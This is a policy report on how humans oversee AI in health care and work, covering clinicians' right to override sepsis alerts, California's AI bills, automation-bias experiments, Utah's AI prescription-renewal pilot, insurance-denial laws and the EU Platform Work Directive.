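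Padding a list with extra items would do little for patients, since a busy doctor can take the first one. There is also a fairly good case for asking developers for shorter explanations, because in experiments extra detail made people worse at catching a model's mistakes.

The FDA's decision to relax oversight of risk scores is harder to defend. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules and might be expected to welcome the change, question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because inadequately validated scores could harm patients. A nurse cannot make up for missing validation at the bedside, because even when she can see that a patient has a dialysis catheter, she cannot see that a score performs badly for people with kidney disease.

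The guidance also does not define when only one option is "clinically appropriate", so developers must initially decide this themselves. A developer who wrongly believes only one treatment is reasonable will build software that hides the alternatives, and may also conclude that the software needs no review.

Cooley objects that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. This is a fair criticism of the citation, but researchers have since found the same problem in experiments with doctors, so the FDA could easily have cited better evidence.

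### What nurses and hospitals report

FDA authorisation does not determine whether a nurse may refuse an alert. At UC Davis, Melissa Beebe believed she needed a doctor's approval to refuse a sepsis protocol, while the hospital called the protocol a recommendation. UC Davis Health says its AI supports staff and that its tools, including sepsis detection, have led to faster treatment and better survival. This is compatible with Beebe's account, because a protocol that saves lives overall can still require a pointless blood test for a patient with leukaemia.

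Beebe was also involved in a dispute over BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. UC Davis began using it on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Before the launch, Beebe, as a union representative, used a right in the nurses' contract to demand a meeting. Managers told the nurses that the device could help detect strokes early, but she objected that slurred speech and drowsiness come first and the sensor measured neither. She told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and often led nowhere. The hospital dropped BioButton after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Beebe says nurses noticed sick patients faster than the device did.

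The hospital had run BioButton alongside its usual monitors, so it could compare the two. The comparison probably mattered more than any single nurse's refusal because it gave managers a reason to stop using the device for everyone.

At Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, staff must examine every patient flagged by a central monitoring team. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimates that about half the alerts are false. He says that answering them takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says that it tests and monitors its tools and that they support clinicians, who still make the decisions. Mitchell's complaint is a real objection to the idea that an order to examine a patient is harmless, because even if the examination doesn't hurt that patient, another may have to wait.

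St. Rose Dominican Hospital, where Adam Hart refused to give fluids, told Scientific American that it sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. Hospital statements like this describe who is meant to decide but not what happens to a nurse who goes against an alert.

Nobody has good figures on how many nurses are in this position. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that 29 percent of the 2,300 members National Nurses United surveyed in 2024 said they could not override AI with their own clinical judgment. The union was campaigning on the issue. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors. They cite the union's survey and the Scientific American article for that claim, so it adds little independent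 evidence, although they also held focus groups with nurses.

### What unions have won

Nurses' unions have negotiated a say in which systems a hospital uses and a right to disagree with those systems on the ward.

The University of California's contract with its nurses guarantees them a central role in selecting, designing and validating new technology, including AI, as Morris (2025) reports in *UC nurses ratify new four-year contract*. It covers 25,000 nurses, including those at UC Davis, and runs until January 2030. The union's summary, the California Nurses Association's *Tentative Agreement Reached*, lists no specific right to override an AI. A 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina goes further on selection by requiring the union's approval before the hospital uses AI, according to National Nurses United.

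New York City nurses won a right to disagree with AI recommendations after a strike that began in January 2026. Peltz (2026) reported a tentative deal on 20 February for more than 4,000 nurses in the NewYork-Presbyterian system. AJMC (2026) reports that the contracts at NewYork-Presbyterian, Montefiore and Mount Sinai all include AI safeguards. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which criticised the settlement from the left, says it lets nurses use their own clinical judgment when they disagree with an AI's recommendation but does not stop AI from replacing them. A later contract at NewYork-Presbyterian's Brooklyn Methodist Hospital also protects nurses' clinical judgment, according to NYSNA, the New York nurses' union.

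A clause like New York's would have answered Beebe's question about whether she could refuse. A say in choosing the hospital's AI tools would have helped her less that night, but it could have led the hospital to exclude leukaemia patients from the alert. Neither measure helps nurses who have no union.

### What California enacted and what it vetoed

In 2026, California's legislature passed two bills that covered clinicians whether or not they belonged to a union. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September.

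From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1979 will require hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, the law covers AI that produces predictions and classifications as well as recommendations, so a sepsis alert would probably count.

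The law also regulates some AI directives explicitly. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), a hospital may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in clinical work reserved for licensed professionals. For example, a hospital could not have an AI talk an untrained assistant through a task that only a nurse may do. But the hospital may still use AI to direct the nurse herself, who has to rely on the vaguer duty to preserve her judgment.

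An earlier version of California's AB 1979 would have required hospitals to make sure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI software's output, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). The California Hospital Association opposed the bill in May, when Farouk (2026) argued in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* that AI tools save lives and reduce clinicians' workload. The association became neutral after legislators amended the bill (California Hospital Association, *Bill Tracker*).

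AB 2575 would have dealt with the cost of refusing. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) describes its terms as they stood in April:

- Employers would have had to tell staff that they could override the software when their judgment or the standard of care required it.
- Employers could not have punished a worker solely for overriding the software or relying on it.
- A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.
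- Developers and hospitals could not have escaped liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the output.

The bill left clinicians' ordinary duties in place, so a nurse who carelessly overrode an alert could still have faced discipline for poor care. Hospitals, doctors' groups and technology companies argued that the bill was too broad and would burden even basic medication alerts that had worked well for years. The University of California estimated that complying would cost it about $30 million a year, mostly to obtain and audit information about vendors' systems.

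According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards. His objection was reasonable, because a hospital accused of punishing an override would probably reply that it had punished bad care, and the commissioner would have to judge that care. But this is a reason to give the decision to someone else. Texas's safe harbor law already has other nurses review disputed assignments, and California could have done something similar for AI overrides.

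Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for. Both bills he vetoed would have protected health care workers, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). From January, a nurse in Beebe's position can argue that a rule requiring a doctor's permission for every refusal leaves her no independent judgment. But she will not have AB 2575's specific protection if her employer disciplines her for refusing before she gets permission.

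### How wrong recommendations affect doctors

The California bills rely on clinicians to notice when an AI is wrong. Legislators working on both bills cited the experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which deliberately biased models made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Later, more specialised experiments have found similar effects.

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately introduced errors into three of the recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 percent for doctors who got error-free recommendations. If the whole difference came from the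 three cases with errors, the doctors scored roughly 23 points lower on those. The errors evidently misled some doctors despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

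AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, distinguishes this tendency to rely too much on a machine from complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine properly because it seldom fails. The experiments mostly measure over-reliance, because they include far more errors than a good system makes and are too short for doctors to become complacent. A doctor who has seen the same tool give 500 correct answers might do worse on the next error than these participants did.

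### Changes that reduced the harm

Michael Bernstein's team, which ran the mock-juror experiments on malpractice, had earlier tested whether how an AI presents its result affects radiologists' mistakes. Six radiologists read chest X-rays and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the same 90 X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with results they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of those results wrong.

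| Condition | Missed abnormalities when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear | Unnecessary follow-up when the AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 51% |
| AI result kept on file | 33% | 86% |
| AI result not kept on file | 27% | 81% |
| AI result kept on file, with a box around any suspicious area | 21% | 81% |

The box reduced missed abnormalities by about a third compared with the same AI without one, possibly because radiologists could see which part of the image the AI was reacting to. Radiologists also followed fewer of the AI's false alarms when the researchers said they would not keep its results. The reduction was small, but it fits the idea that people agree with a machine partly because somebody might later see that they disagreed.

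Even with the best of these designs, the radiologists did far worse on those 12 X-rays than they had without the AI. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only six readers and four wrong all-clears. A hospital could hardly copy the condition in which nobody kept the AI's results, because it needs them to find faults in the system. It could instead keep the results for safety reviews and bar managers from using them in appraisals.

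Another possible remedy is to have clinicians commit to a view before they see the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the change did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

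Nurses quoted by Scientific American want alerts to list the signals that triggered them, and Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, agrees that a score alone is not enough. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts which patients will develop bedsores. Robbie Freeman, a former nurse who leads digital projects there, says staff use the tool a great deal, partly because the nurse who proposed it trains her colleagues to use it. High use does not show that the tool is accurate, but a nurse who knows wound care is well placed to teach others when to doubt it.

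### When overriding the AI harms the patient

A clinician can also hurt a patient by rejecting a correct recommendation, and this matters more as AI improves. AI systems now do better than doctors on some diagnostic tests. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference material. Access to GPT-4 raised the median score from 74 to 76 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 is considerably weaker than today's systems, but working alone it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only the usual material. The doctors who could consult it therefore often had a better answer available and did not use it.

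Written cases leave out much of what a nurse or doctor sees in a real patient, so this result does not show that clinicians on a ward should defer to AI. Ziad Obermeyer, the physician who criticised nH Predict's training data, points out that electronic records often omit how a patient walks or answers questions.

Most evidence from real wards concerns sepsis, which can be fatal if treatment is delayed. The American Medical Association describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert that asks a clinician to evaluate the patient and confirm whether sepsis is likely. When clinicians confirmed a correct alert within three hours, the median time to a first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter than when they did not. The researchers also found lower mortality among patients with prompt confirmation. They adjusted for how ill the patients were but did not randomise the delays, and clinicians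 may respond faster to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat.

Sepsis mortality in UC San Diego's emergency departments was 17 percent lower after they introduced an AI alert, according to the university's *Study*. The study compared patients before and after the launch, so other improvements in care could explain part of the drop.

These results make it hard to defend a right to ignore sepsis alerts altogether, but they don't support making every alert an order to treat. The TREWS benefit appeared when a clinician looked at the patient promptly and agreed with the alert. At UC San Diego, the alert goes to nurses, who review the case with a doctor before deciding on treatment. A hospital that wants the same benefit has to make sure someone sees the patient quickly, which depends on how many nurses are on shift and how many false alarms they are already answering.

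## What controls apply when an AI renews a prescription or decides on insurance cover?

Software that renews prescriptions or helps decide insurance cover can determine what care a patient gets, whereas a sepsis alert has no effect until a nurse or doctor acts on it. Utah is testing software that its developer expects will soon renew prescriptions without waiting for a doctor, and American insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for.

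### How Utah let software renew prescriptions

American law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can suspend such rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the field, which for prescriptions is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

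Both signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot, and the service launched in January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. For 12 months, extendable once by up to a year, the Division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also waives some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. It will not discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as they relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

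That last promise keeps the licensing board from blaming a doctor for a decision he did not make, but it also means the name on a prescription may belong to someone who never considered the case.

A patient who wants a renewal goes through these steps:

1. She creates an account and proves her identity.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name to hers.
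3. The software checks Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent dose or schedule.
4. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health.
5. The software either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to her pharmacy, or passes the case to a doctor who works with Doctronic.

She can ask for a doctor at any point. The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

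The pharmacist receives the AI's instruction, and the patient is the person affected. Doctronic has to tell the pharmacist that an AI produced the renewal, and the pharmacist can send it to one of the company's doctors instead of dispensing the drug. This check is valuable because the pharmacist can see the patient. For example, a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and Doctronic cannot (Drug Topics, 2026).

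### Which drugs, and on what information

The list has about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants, birth control pills and statins. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose.

Doctronic does not have to see the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring this, according to its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), because Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed but not whether the patient's kidneys have since begun to fail. The office decided instead that Doctronic should ask patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and record why any patients decline. A strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate. The office also noted that Utah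 pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on their own dispensing records.

But the office relied partly on the claim that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most. The same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results before Doctronic can keep renewing two blood thinners and an antiplatelet drug, and a blood test for people taking a common diuretic. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The proposals are sensible, but they show that the original list included drugs that are hard to renew safely without more information.

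### The medical board's objection

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, in 5 to 10 percent of cases |

Other accounts differ. Dinsmore describes the first phase as 250 renewals for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase. The office can amend the plan in writing, so either figure could reflect a later change.

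The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter, dated 20 April 2026, asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal is a new clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or begun taking a drug that interacts with the one being renewed. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) places the letter in March and reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme.

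The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role is advisory, and that the AI office can change or cancel the pilot at any time. It adds that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This answers the demand for an immediate halt fairly well, but not the objection to the third phase, when most patients will get their drugs without any doctor looking at the request. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

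Doctronic's founders argue that delay is dangerous too. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting weeks for an appointment is at risk. But about three months after the pilot's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had no robust evidence of benefits and had put off measuring most of them until later phases.

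Federal regulators have had little visible role. Doctronic regards its service as medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The exemption for clinical decision support would not apply, because the chatbot deals with patients.

### What the first results show

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They thought 69 percent of the cases the AI had referred needed a doctor.

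Fierce Healthcare adds that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned and usually thought they could go ahead. Agreement rose to 97 percent when approval by either doctor was counted. This method could only raise the figure, because the second doctor did not re-examine the renewals the first had approved. If he had, he would probably have questioned some of them.

The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewer might have no reason to suspect bleeding. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the licensing board that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the system is safe to work independently. Public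 Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supports suspension, warned that busy reviewers may simply approve whatever the software recommends.

Some of the signs are reassuring. By the office's three-month update, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as posing anywhere from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team found weaknesses when it deliberately tried to misuse the system, but the office judged that harm to ordinary users was unlikely.

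### What 250 reviewed patients can prove

Even a perfect first phase would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the AI makes a harmful error in a share *p* of cases, the probability of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly

*p* = 3 / *n*

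With no harmful errors in *n* cases, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Counting each patient as one case, the pilot's phases would support these limits:

| Cases reviewed with no harmful error | Error rate could still be as high as | Errors in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 240 |
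| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

If the first 250 renewals included no harmful errors, the real rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent, though it could be far lower. A single harmful error would raise that limit to about 1.9 percent. Even with a clean record, the state would know only the 1.2 percent limit when it allowed renewals to reach pharmacies before a doctor had seen them. At a rate of 1.2 percent, 12 of the 1,000 patients in the second phase would receive a harmful renewal.

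The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful error, that later patients resemble the first 250, and that the company does not change the software, none of which is certain. With 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients average little more than one per drug, so a clean record would show almost nothing about blood thinners. Reviewing 250 renewals in each drug class, as Dinsmore describes, would be much better, because the 1.2 percent limit would then apply to each class separately. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar whom TechTarget quotes, warns that companies may significantly change a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. After such a change, the count should restart, at least for the kinds of decision that the change affects.

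The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving on, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. The state also needs to know how often doctors make harmful errors when they renew prescriptions, so that it can compare the AI with them. A limit of 1.2 percent would be reassuring if the doctors' rate were 2 percent, but if their rate were 0.1 percent, 250 clean cases would be far too few. Utah could measure the doctors' rate by giving the same requests to doctors who cannot see the AI's answers, then asking independent specialists to judge both sets of answers.

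In the third phase, at least 90 percent of renewals will never be reviewed by a doctor. A monthly sample can reveal a fault that affects many patients, but it will miss most individual mistakes. For those patients, the pharmacist will be the only professional able to stop the renewal before they take the drug.

### Who pays if a renewal causes harm

Under the agreement, an injured patient can still sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the state agencies. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic's malpractice insurance explicitly covers its AI.

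However, the company claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would nearly always be $200. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals under the pilot from the limit, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment. A court might have refused to enforce the terms anyway, but they could have discouraged patients from suing. The state read them four months after the launch and should have done so beforehand.

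Mello thinks the agreement is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The waiver of the duty to give patients their records could also make it harder for an injured patient to bring a claim, because she has to show what the chatbot asked and what she answered. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision, so the evidence should exist, but she may need a lawyer to get it.

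### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah went further and authorised an AI from another company, Nolla Health, to write initial prescriptions for acne. The one-year pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. Doctors must still review every case, according to *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026), so headlines about prescriptions "without a doctor" can be misleading.

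With a renewal, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. Nolla's AI makes the first assessment itself, so it can go wrong in more ways, such as by mistaking another skin condition for acne. But a wrong cream will usually do less harm than a wrong blood thinner. The size of the possible harm is a better guide to how much review a system needs than whether the prescription is new.

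### Laws that require a clinician to refuse cover

When an insurer's software wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer loses money, but when it wrongly refuses one, the patient may go without care. Several American states have therefore made rules about refusals and left insurers free to automate approvals.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known example. It bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on the grounds of medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may still sort requests and summarise records, but it must not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Insurers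 must also let state regulators inspect it.

Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial personally, using independent judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas forbids using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly", which on its face is stricter than requiring a person to make the final decision.

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each case can decide 48 in an eight-hour day, so an insurer whose reviewers each sign several hundred a day is probably not giving patients the consideration California requires. Regulators could check this by looking at when reviewers open and close each file. They could also compare how often reviewers and independent doctors reject the software's suggestions on the same cases.

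There is evidence that a clinician's signature is not enough to prevent wrongful denials. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a study of denials by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers during one week of June 2019. Independent reviewers found that 13 percent of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules, even though federal rules already required a physician or another suitable professional to review such denials. The study did not test AI, so it cannot show whether software makes reviewers better or worse.

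State laws also leave out many people. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Medicare Advantage is mainly a federal matter too, so SB 1120 would not have protected the patients whose stays nH Predict was used to forecast. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, but patients still depend on a reviewer having the time and freedom to disagree with a forecast.

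### Medicare's WISeR model

In January 2026, the federal government brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which had seldom required advance approval. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is planned to run for six years. It applies to a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulator implants and some knee surgery, and excludes emergency care.

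A doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient, or treat first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private technology companies assess the requests with AI and other tools. Their software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request fails Medicare's rules. The doctor can then discuss the case with a reviewer, resubmit the request any number of times, or provide the treatment and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay.

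The main weakness is how Medicare pays the companies. They receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. If a company's share were 10 percent, a refusal that saved $10,000 would earn it $1,000. The company also employs or hires the clinicians who confirm its refusals. Unlimited resubmission reduces the incentive to refuse, because a company saves Medicare nothing if it eventually approves the treatment, but this helps only patients whose doctors keep resubmitting. Medicare could do more by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of refusals and charging the companies for the wrong ones.

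### Who can stop a wrong decision

| | Utah renewals | Insurance decisions |
|---|---|---|
| More dangerous mistake | Approving a drug the patient should not take | Refusing care the patient needs |
| Who can stop it beforehand | A doctor in phase one; after that, only the pharmacist or the patient | The insurer's or contractor's clinician |
| Who can correct it afterwards | A doctor who reviews the case, if one does | Appeal reviewers and, eventually, a judge |
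| Who can change the system | The AI office, which can suspend the pilot at any time | State insurance regulators or Medicare |

At first, both arrangements require a clinician to guard against the more dangerous mistake. Utah plans to remove that clinician once the evidence seems good enough, while the insurance laws keep theirs indefinitely. Utah is more honest about what the review is for, because it at least measures how often the doctors and the AI disagree. If nobody tests the permanent reviewers, they could offer less protection than Utah's temporary ones, whose work the state checks.

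Patients are also much better placed to notice a wrongful refusal of cover than a wrongful renewal. Someone whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment can appeal, though few people do, and those who win may already have gone without care or paid for it themselves. A patient whose blood thinner Doctronic wrongly renews has got the drug she asked for, and has no reason to complain until she starts to bleed. Utah therefore cannot rely on complaints to reveal dangerous renewals, and has to check patients' records and follow up on their health.

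## How are workers directed by algorithms and AI managers protected?

Utah's pilot and the insurance laws began by putting a licensed professional between the software and the patient. A delivery-app courier may have nobody between her and the software. The app offers her jobs, times her and collects customers' ratings, and it may lock her out of her account if her figures are poor. She is both the recipient of its instructions and the person affected when it evaluates how well she followed them.

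Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts ordinary software as well as AI, and includes tools that only partly automate a manager's task, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, published in 2025, 90 percent of the American managers said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. These figures don't measure how much the tools decide, because a firm with a single scheduling program counts the same as one that lets software do most of a supervisor's job. More than a quarter of the managers worried that it was unclear who would answer for a tool's mistakes.

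An October 2026 EU survey produced a lower figure. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed used AI or algorithmic management. The current uses that 36 percent named included performance monitoring. The two surveys measured different things, and smaller firms have fewer people to manage, so the gap does not mean that use has fallen.

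### Jobs, quotas and shifts

Platforms usually present a delivery or a ride as an offer that the driver may decline. But Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), of Human Rights Watch, report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that drivers in a dozen countries told the organisation they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. For those drivers the offer was a directive, because they risked a penalty for refusing it.

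Deliveroo's shift-booking system put similar pressure on its Italian riders. Riders with better records could choose their shifts earlier, and missing a booked shift hurt a rider's record whatever the reason. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the system unlawfully penalised people who had been ill or on strike. The system failed the tracking condition for meaningful human control because it responded to absences but not to the reasons for them.

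The handheld scanner that shows a warehouse worker which item to fetch can also record how many she fetches an hour and how long she pauses. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and has banned quotas that leave no time for meal breaks or using the toilet. The state fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas and judged workers over a long period, relative to the whole site's performance.

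A relative standard can be harder on workers than a fixed one. If a warehouse warns the slowest 5% of its workers, just as many get warnings when everybody speeds up by a tenth, and nobody can say in advance what pace would be enough to avoid one.

Shops direct workers mainly through the rota. The scheduling systems that Lee and colleagues classed as managers set who works when and at which station, and human supervisors deal with anyone who ignores the plan.

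On some platforms, software also disciplines workers. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those, or about 15% of respondents, were later cleared of wrongdoing. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the share among all platform workers could be lower.

Algorithmic management also affects workers who keep their accounts. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, which links algorithmic performance monitoring with greater job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This association doesn't show that monitoring causes these problems, because employers with stressful workplaces may be the most inclined to install it.

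### What the EU requires of delivery and ride-hailing platforms

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, regulates the software that manages them. It covers systems that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting these workers, including those about assignments, pay and accounts. A platform therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling its software's output a recommendation, as SCHUFA tried to do with its credit scores. Most of the rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

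By a courier's first working day, the platform must tell her which systems monitor her or make decisions about her, the main factors they use, and how much each factor counts. It must also tell her the grounds on which it may suspend her account. The platform must give her this information again before any change that affects her working conditions. It may not process data on her emotional state or her private conversations, or use her data to predict whether she will exercise a right such as joining a union.

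The platform must employ enough people to oversee the software and ensure they have the competence, training and authority to override its decisions. It may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this job. California's AB 2575, which the governor vetoed, would have given clinicians similar protection, but the platform rules protect the company's own overseers, who may never meet a courier.

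The courier herself gets much less protection if she refuses an instruction. The platform may not punish her for complaining or for using her rights under the directive, but those rights do not include refusing a job without an effect on her rating. Article 12 comes closest, by forbidding platforms to use automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health. An employed courier could argue that a system breaks this rule if it penalises her for refusing unsafe deliveries. Self-employed couriers cannot use this argument, because Article 12 covers only employees.

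The rules are stricter when the platform restricts, suspends or terminates a worker's account. A human must make the decision, and the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the authority to deal with the case. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must give a reasoned written reply within two weeks.

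A courier who earns €100 a day and works five days a week could lose €1,000 in the two weeks before she learns that her suspension was a mistake. The directive entitles her to redress, including compensation, for breaches of her rights, but she may have to bring a claim to get it. The rights to an explanation and a review also exclude people who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation on online platforms, which may include some self-employed drivers. The requirement that a human take the decision still protects business users.

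At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives. If they find that decisions have infringed someone's rights, they must prevent more such decisions by changing the system or, if necessary, abandoning it. This goes further than many appeals processes, which only correct individual cases.

The directive also makes it easier for workers to prove they are employees. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform has to disprove it. Those facts include how the platform uses automated systems to organise the work. So a platform that in practice gives couriers orders through its app will find it harder to argue that they are self-employed.

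### Which countries met the deadline

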